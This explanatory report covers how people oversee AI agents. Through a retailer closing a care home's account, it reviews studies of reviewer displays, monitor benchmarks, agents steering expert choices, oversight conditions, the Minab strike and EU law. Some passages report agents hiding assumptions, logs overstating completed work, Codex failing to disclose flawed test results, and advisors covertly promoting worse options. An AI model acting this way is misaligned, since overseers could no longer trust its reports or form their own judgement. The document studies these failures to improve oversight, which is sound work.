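The physician should immediately return to approving decisions in advance after one dangerous mistake, at least until someone understands why it happened. Advance approval should also return when there is a new model, a new drug on the list or a new group of patients, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. A backlog of after-the-fact reviews is another reason to bring it back. If the physician is three weeks behind, patients may have finished the treatment before anyone notices that it was wrong.

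Before an organisation loosens review, it should decide who can reverse the change and on what grounds. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026, three months after the Doctronic pilot began, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state had nonetheless added three more such pilots by October, including the one for acne, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports.

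The acne pilot has some protection against its safeguards being quietly loosened. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't change its safety protocol unless the state's AI office and its licensing division both sign. The permission also expires after twelve months unless the parties extend the agreement. The retailer could copy both rules for its account closures, but it should make review much easier to tighten than to loosen. Any reviewer who sees a dangerous closure should be able to restore advance approval the same day, and removing it again should require a manager's signature.

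## Giving reviewers evidence and getting an independent judgement

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes closing the care home's account, and a rule sends the proposal to a rested reviewer with plenty of time. Whether the reviewer catches the mistake depends largely on what is on the screen. If it shows only the agent's account of its work, the reviewer will struggle to find anything the agent missed. If it opens with the agent's recommendation, the reviewer may agree without forming their own view.

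### Showing what the agent did

Most agents keep a step-by-step record of their work, which is the obvious thing to show a reviewer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies led from Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its plan, every action with a reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

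In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering pizza with two side dishes, read the agent's log and believed that it had added all three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

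Participants found the full record repetitive and hard to pick up again after doing something else. The second study therefore tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
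|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Answer with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own tasks and only about two dozen judgements of wrong answers, so the checklist may have done best partly because its tasks were easier. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still go wrong in a step that the flowchart doesn't show. For example, "Checked the claims, checked the fraud policy, proposed closure" describes a good way to handle a suspicious account, even when the agent is wrongly proposing to close the care home's account.

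For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist and assumptions to the full record and highlighted the relevant evidence. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the original display for four answers and the new one for the other four. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

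| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. Participants caught wrong answers about 15% faster with the new display, but they didn't catch any more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. The study is far too small to rule out a modest improvement in catching wrong answers, but a retailer would have no evidence that buying this display would help it catch more bad closures.

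The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record indicated that the agent had met it, even if it hadn't. Software that filled in the ticks automatically could easily make the same mistake, because it would read the same record. The retailer's screen should show the delivery records themselves, not a tick beside "delivery records checked" because the agent reported checking them.

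Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so real catch rates may be lower with either display.

### Finding choices the agent didn't report

Participants liked the list of assumptions because it showed them choices they hadn't known about. In the aquarium task, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, also points out that a researcher who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used and which files it opened.

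In the Microsoft studies, the researchers wrote these lists by hand. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can find such choices on their own. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In one part, the researchers deleted conditions from a program's requirements. The model has to find behaviour in the program that the document no longer settles.
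- Another part contains programs with five planted changes that break the written requirements but pass the existing tests, such as replacing an exact-match score with a looser one.
- The last part uses real programming sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model has to find the decision that the user was about to object to.

The last part is closest to a reviewer's job. Given the raw session, the eight models tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Sun and colleagues then used software to group each session into units containing a request, the agent's actions and its reply, with links to the original text. All eight models improved, to between 37% and 61%. Longer sessions were harder, and three of the models, working from raw sessions, averaged 67% on the shortest third and 42% on the longest.

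A monitor like this is worth having if it adds a line to the reviewer's screen such as "The agent treated all six claims as coming from one household." But the agent may still have made questionable choices when the list is empty. Two participants in Microsoft's third study were right to suspect that the display was leaving something out when it listed few or no assumptions.

Sun and colleagues also added their review method to Codex and gave it five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the agent's connection tests had passed using stored responses, without contacting the live service. In another, a new method had beaten the old one, but the two had been tuned by different amounts. Codex disclosed none of the five problems without the added review and all five with it. Because the five cases were hand-picked, they show that the review can work but not how often it does. The benchmark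 tests models rather than people, so it's still unknown how much these warnings improve a person's decisions.

### Choosing a check that can expose the fault

A reviewer can have the right evidence and still check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this happens. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one function correctly, one with an obvious failure and one with a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automated checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

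They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%). The researchers then showed them how their three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%).

One function added up what each member of a gym owed. It had to count approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds too. The amounts below are invented, but they show which tests reveal the defect:

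| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 | No |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 | No |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |

Running the example supplied with the task and asking the agent to look over its code are generic checks that might not reveal this defect. The test with the cancelled charge is better thought out because it addresses a real billing risk, but it is the wrong risk for this defect. Only the refund test gives different results for correct and defective code. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code.

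Participants nearly always checked something. In 65 of the 71 attempts at silent defects, they went beyond the automated checks, but in 23 of those they tried only generic checks. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
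| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

People checked about as often in both rounds. More of their checks addressed the task's own risks in round two, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance. They improved more clearly at recognising the defect. In round one, participants produced evidence of the defect 15 times and failed to see what it meant four times. In round two, they missed it once in 20 times. This is a good reason to write down the expected result before running a check, since someone who has written "$0" is unlikely to overlook "$40".

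Seeing their results probably made participants more careful. One said the failure made them suspect "a trap in the questions". But every participant got this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The overall rates also depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a function that merged class times. A third of the tasks had a silent defect, far more than most reviewers would face at work.

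Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of misses. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 misses that had a rating. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after they saw their results. So asking a reviewer "Are you sure?" won't identify the decisions that need another look.

Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although fixing a defect itself takes time. They also spent a larger share of the task not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An organisation that counts clicks or messages as a sign of careful review could therefore reward the wrong reviewers.

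An obvious failure seemed to make people careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this needs repeating.

Skill in the underlying work also mattered. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but another study suggests the same. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts finished less but more often broke the problem into parts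 and examined the agent's output.

### How an agent's preference becomes the reviewer's

Unlike the billing function, many decisions have no single right answer. The retailer could reasonably close a suspicious account or suspend it for 48 hours while someone investigates. The experiment behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that experts who use an agent still make these choices themselves, which the article notes is the usual assumption.

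Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, analyse data with Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand its advisory service for farms or close it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices that participants had to make along the way:

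- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- which of two standard methods to use to compare farms
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

Each choice was between two defensible options. For each participant and each choice, the researchers secretly flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. They told the agent to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to switch if the data clearly favoured the other one.

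Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The coin also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be chance. The agent may still have influenced the final recommendation through the four earlier choices. The sides it took on those choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

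KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar effect that predates AI. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly didn't. A retailer therefore can't find out whether its reviewers think independently by asking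 them.

The main limit of Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment is that the two options were equally defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. In that situation, it can be sensible to take the option on offer and save the effort for something else. The experiment doesn't show that the same people would have accepted a bad option. It also used only one task, with invented data and an agent instructed to take sides. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had begun.

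But ordinary agents also favour some options over others. KIberblick reports that an agent given no side to argue for picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If every reviewer at a company works with the same agent, it could sway them all in the same direction, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Another experiment did use bad options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, each with one best option and three worse ones. Advisors with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of people still called these advisors helpful. The result suggests that people can be steered towards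 clearly worse options, though the participants weren't reviewing an agent's work as part of their job.

Taking the agent away would be a poor remedy. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses of the farming data done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes rather than 90. The aim is to keep that help while making sure someone else judges the important choices.

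### When an explanation makes things worse

Showing reviewers an agent's reasons can backfire, though many companies hope it will help them notice when the reasons are bad. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators screen real entries to a competition for projects with a social benefit. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the same recommendation with a written explanation.

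The recommendation alone improved people's decisions. Adding the explanation made them follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow advice to reject entries, including ones that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. The researchers conclude that people were reading the explanation instead of checking for themselves.

This matters for account closures, which are also a kind of rejection. Suppose the agent writes, "Six claims in 31 days fit a known pattern of refund abuse, and the regular spacing suggests planning." The only facts in that sentence are the number and dates of the claims, although it sounds like a case for closing the account. The agent would write the same thing about the care home's account.

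The reviewer still needs to know which facts the agent relied on, since one of them may be wrong. The retailer could list those facts with links to the original records and hide the agent's written argument until the reviewer has made a first judgement. The study didn't test this arrangement. Its evaluators were also judging how promising new ideas were, which even an expert panel can get wrong, so the effect might be smaller for decisions that depend on a fact the reviewer can check.

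### Getting a judgement before the agent's

Temporarily hiding the agent's argument is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think about a problem before or while they get help from an AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that it can reduce overreliance on AI, meaning that people accept wrong advice less often. One of their designs had people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested a gentler version that gives people only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. Most of this research concerns advice on single decisions, so it's less clear how well the findings apply to reviewing the long record of an agent's work.

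Having reviewers record their own view first is probably the easiest way of getting an independent judgement to adopt. It may have limited the damage from wrong AI feedback in the X-ray study described earlier. The farming experiment is less encouraging. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. That is lower than the 86% for all choices, but people who take a side early may have stronger opinions. Stating a view in conversation with an agent is also a weaker commitment than writing down a decision before seeing the agent's.

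A recorded first view is therefore only partial protection, but it also shows when the agent changed a reviewer's mind. The change may be right, since the agent may have found something the reviewer missed. The retailer should ask reviewers who switch to name the fact that persuaded them, such as "the parcels were on sale online the next day", rather than just say that the agent's case was convincing.

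Reviewers often consider only the option in front of them, and comparing alternatives helps with this. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Either is easy to try. But if the agent writes every argument, it can still make the option it prefers sound best, so the reviewer should find at least one fact for each serious option in the original records.

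Checking those records matters because an agent's summary can repeat its mistake instead of revealing it. The participant who ordered side dishes with a pizza needed to look in the cart, because reading the log more carefully wouldn't have helped. A second AI model that reads only the first agent's summary has the same problem. The reviewer needs to open at least one record that the agent's mistake couldn't have changed, but doesn't need to open them all.

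### A procedure for one review

These methods fit into a single review of about ten minutes. Suppose the reviewer opens the care home case. The screen shows the words "Close account: suspected fraud", links to the customer's records and an empty box, but hides the agent's reasons.

1. The reviewer writes down what would make the closure a mistake. Here the obvious answer is that the parcels really did go missing.
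2. The reviewer opens the original records. The account has placed 34 orders this month, for people with 19 different surnames, all at one address. Six of those parcels led to claims.
3. The reviewer picks a check whose result depends on whether the closure is right, and predicts the result. If the customer is lying, the courier's location data should put all six parcels at the customer's door. The data puts them at a building 200 metres away.
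4. The reviewer records a provisional decision with a reason: "Keep open. The courier left six parcels at the wrong building."
5. The reviewer reveals the agent's case, including its assumptions and anything it looked for but couldn't find. It turns out that the agent applied a rule about households that make more than three claims a month. It assumed that the account belonged to one household, and it never opened the location data.
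6. The reviewer compares the realistic options, which are closing the account, freezing new orders for 48 hours, phoning the customer or doing nothing. A freeze would leave thirty residents without deliveries. A phone call takes five minutes and confirms that the address is a care home.
7. The reviewer makes the final decision and, if it differs from the provisional one, names the fact that changed it. In this case it doesn't differ. The reviewer refuses the closure and adds "care home" to the customer record.

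The third step matters most. Asking the agent to recalculate its fraud score would be a generic check, because the score would be the same for the care home as for a thief. The location data distinguishes the two well enough to stop an immediate closure, though it isn't conclusive, since a dishonest customer might exploit a courier's real mistake.

Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence, so the retailer should try it on old cases where it already knows the answer. The first step is the weakest because it relies on the reviewer to think of what could have gone wrong. The retailer can help by displaying a list of past causes of wrongful closures, such as shared addresses, courier errors and stolen passwords. It should leave every item unticked and still ask reviewers to add a possibility of their own, or they may treat the list as complete.

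The procedure is worth the extra time for closures. If a review takes ten minutes instead of six, it costs $2 more. On the earlier figures, uncaught mistakes would cost an average of $100 per closure, so raising the catch rate by two percentage points would cover the extra $2. Reviewing twenty closures a day would take three hours and twenty minutes, and the ten large payments would take another hour and forty minutes.

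## Choosing reviewers and giving them the authority to refuse

A reviewer's refusal to close the care home's account helps only if the account stays open. If the agent has already locked the customer out, or a manager reverses the refusal an hour later to clear the queue, the reviewer's ten minutes of careful work make no difference. So besides attention, information and skill, a reviewer needs the power to change the outcome and a reason to use it.

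### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. An organisation can turn each condition into a question about a particular reviewer. Suppose the retailer picks an employee called Priya to review account closures:

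| Condition | What it means | Question about Priya | Sign that the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | If Priya refuses a closure, does the account stay open? | Managers usually reverse her refusals |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to prevent it | Can she open the records that would show a closure was wrong, and does she understand them? | She sees only the agent's summary |
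| Self-control | The person can choose any available action and follow through | Can she keep her mind on each case and act on her conclusion? | She reviews closures while answering customers' calls |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Does she want to stop bad closures even when that takes time? | Her bonus depends on how fast she clears the queue |

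The first question is the easiest to test. Priya can refuse a closure on a dummy account, and someone can check the next day whether the account is still open. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's decisions. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. An employee who expects a reprimand for halting the line may never do it.

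Authority may also affect how well informed reviewers feel. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are people's own impressions, but a reviewer who thinks nobody acts on refusals may well stop opening the records.

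The four conditions are more useful for explaining why a review failed than for predicting that one will work. Sterz and colleagues say a reviewer has enough knowledge when she knows enough to achieve her aims, but it's hard to tell whether Priya does until someone has counted the errors she catches. The retailer could reasonably judge that all four conditions are met and still find that she misses most of the bad closures.

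### Who should review

The best person to review account closures is probably someone who used to handle them. In the study of silent defects in code, programming skill strongly affected how many defects people fixed, while experience with AI agents had no clear effect. The retailer should therefore prefer a former fraud investigator to the engineer who set up the agent, though the engineer should be available to answer questions.

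The reviewer also needs time. Reviewing the day's closures and large payments takes five hours, at ten minutes each. If the retailer adds those hours to Priya's full-time customer service job, she will have to neglect one of the two. Her manager should first take away five hours of her other work.

The reviewer shouldn't gain or lose from approving. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview while also checking that a hiring system is fair. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. At the retailer, a fraud manager with a target for reducing false claims would have a reason to approve account closures, and a sales manager with a target for active accounts would have a reason to refuse them.

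Protecting a reviewer whose refusals cause delay is harder, because even a good reviewer's refusals will mostly turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose Priya reviews 100 closures in a week, of which two are wrong. She stops 80% of wrong closures and 5% of sound ones:

| | Closures | Stopped by Priya | Approved by Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Sound | 98 | 4.9 | 93.1 |

About three-quarters of her refusals delay a closure that should have gone ahead. Her manager hears about those delays within days, but a customer whose account was wrongly closed may leave without complaining. At $5,000 for each wrongful closure, her refusals save the retailer about $8,000 a week, so they are worth it unless each unnecessary delay costs more than about $1,600.

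A manager who judged Priya by how many of her refusals turned out to be right would push her towards approving more. It would be fairer to judge whether each refusal was reasonable given what she could see at the time. The retailer could also let a refusal stand until someone outside the team that runs the agent reverses it, with a written reason.

Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may avoid overriding it, especially if they can't easily explain their doubts. So Priya should have to write a one-line reason whether she approves or refuses.

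Reviewers with dull jobs can have the opposite problem and override a system just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of the reviewer's job, argues that reviewers are more likely to have suitable intentions if their work is satisfying. One easy step would be to tell Priya what happened to the customers whose closures she refused, so she can see which refusals helped.

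### When the user is also the overseer

Many agents have no separate reviewer, because the person who gave the agent its task also approves its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that at each approval prompt, users have to judge the action as an expert would, think about what could go wrong, and remember the plan and what the agent has already done. They do this while trying to finish their own work.

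Users also have a conflict of interest. Suppose a sales manager at the retailer asks the agent to tidy up the customer list before a 5 p.m. meeting, and at 4:40 it asks permission to merge 60 accounts that look like duplicates. The manager knows best what "tidy up" meant, but refusing means going into the meeting without the list, while a bad merge would mostly harm the customers.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note that an agent's actions often affect people other than the user. An agent might cancel another passenger's trip or edit a record that colleagues share. This suggests that users can approve actions that mainly affect themselves, such as reorganising their own files, but that a second person should approve an action when a mistake could seriously harm someone else. In those cases, the user should also explain in a sentence what they wanted.

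Having a second person review an action takes time, and that person knows less about the task, so it makes sense only for a small share of actions. Someone who works alone could have the agent save its serious actions for the end, then review them all in one sitting. They would still have a conflict of interest, but they wouldn't be reviewing in the middle of other work.

### Blame without control

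In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but this person protects the system and the reputations of those who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water from the reactor. The control room didn't display the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that a clogged pipe had been causing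 trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and cut corners on maintenance. The operators had the power to shut off the pumps, but lacked the information to use it well.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These conditions help to separate fair blame from unfair blame. Suppose Priya approves the closure of the care home's account after 29 seconds with an uninformative screen. Her name is on the approval, but most of the responsibility lies with whoever chose the screen and the length of the queue. If she had the courier's records, ten minutes and no pressure to approve, but approved the closure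 without checking them, it would be fair to blame her rather than treat her as a crumple zone.

To tell these cases apart later, the retailer should record what the screen showed, how many cases Priya had already reviewed that day and whether anyone had set a deadline. Without this record, investigators will have little evidence except her approval.

### The case against relying on human oversight

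Green (2021) goes further than Elish in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. After surveying 41 policies from around the world, Green argues that most people can't do the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes bad systems look acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people, then answer its critics by pointing out that a person checks it. If something goes wrong, the frontline employee takes the blame, even though senior officials chose the algorithm.

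In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have given the same sentence without the score. Green points out that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the judge's discretion isn't shielding defendants from the score's errors.

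Green also cites evidence that the power to refuse can make decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and so detained more people. They were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. An organisation should therefore check its reviewers' refusals, as well as their approvals, for errors and bias.

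Some evidence is more encouraging, such as a study Green mentions in which staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the research Green cites concerns people who use a score or prediction to make a decision, so it doesn't settle how well a trained reviewer with good records can check an agent's action. But the low catch rate in Anthropic's trial suggests that Green's worry applies to agents too.

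A reviewer can be useful even without catching many errors in advance, which is the best reply to Green. If the care home's manager phones to complain, someone at the retailer has to listen, look at the evidence and be able to reopen the account. The manager can supply facts that neither the agent nor the first reviewer had, which makes an appeal much easier to judge than the original closure. Naming a reviewer with real authority also gives the customer someone who must explain the decision.

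Shi and DiFranzo make a related point, which is that a log doesn't amount to accountability. Someone must be able to question the decision and require a correction. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and recorded which safeguards each one clearly showed:

| Safeguard | Documents that clearly showed it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| A record for monitoring what the agent did | 37 |
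| Where someone can step in | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to recover from a mistake | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge a decision | 1 |

The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have safeguards they don't describe in public, though customers can't use an appeal route they don't know about.

Green answers that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the time or knowledge to complain. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it doesn't justify removing them. Green doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight, and proposes that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should publish a written justification, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after public review.

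A company can adopt most of this without a public vote. The retailer could make Priya accountable for individual closures and an executive accountable for the arrangement, including the queue's length and the decision to let an agent propose closures at all. The executive would have to show evidence that review works before the agent starts. Appeals should go to someone other than the person who approved the closure, since people are often reluctant to find fault with their own decisions.

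### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target.

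The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that under US doctrine, military commanders decide whether to strike. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision in this case, but that leaves open what the person knew and how long they had to decide.

Press accounts of the strike on an Iranian school differ in how much they blame AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation under a headline that overstates the evidence. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. Semafor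 also reports that newer images showed a separate entrance and new walls, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform itself contained alerts. If that is right, people with the power to wait had information that something might be wrong and chose to go ahead. A better screen wouldn't have fixed that, because somebody needed the authority to hold the strike until an analyst had looked at a recent image, and confidence that superiors would support the delay.

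Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. Until it does, the public can't tell how much the AI contributed or whether anyone reviewed its recommendation properly.

### What EU law requires

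The main rule on human oversight in the European Union is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the 2024 text that Sterz and colleagues quote, the people who oversee a system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

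- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give this role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these rules cover the reviewer's power and information fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about the reviewer's intentions, so an organisation has to address bonuses and conflicts of interest on its own initiative.

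The rule on automation bias is weaker than it sounds. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people had been trained and explicitly told to check the system. A company could warn every reviewer about automation bias and still find that they accept almost everything.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will follow on 2 August 2028. The Annex III areas include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary,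 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 14 therefore probably won't cover the retailer's customer-service agent, but it probably would cover a system that ranked the retailer's job applicants.

The same amendment softened a separate duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to help develop that understanding.

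Details of how to comply are still scarce. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying these requirements, so anyone setting up a high-risk system should check for the latest version. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. By October 2026, only one such standard on high-risk systems, covering quality management, had appeared.

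Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Whether Article 22 covers a closed shopping account depends on how seriously the closure affects the customer.

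Green worries that companies can escape Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. Regulators have tried to prevent this. They expect the reviewer to be able to overturn the decision and to know enough to take all the relevant facts into account, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains. Under some official guidance, a decision may also count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test on its own, since even a perfect reviewer will nearly always agree with an accurate agent.

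None of these provisions explicitly requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest, since it requires oversight to be effective, and Sterz and colleagues expect courts to have to decide what that means. An organisation could satisfy the five points on paper with a reviewer who misses most mistakes. In court, a measured catch rate would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a policy naming the person in charge.

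## How people lose skill at work they only oversee

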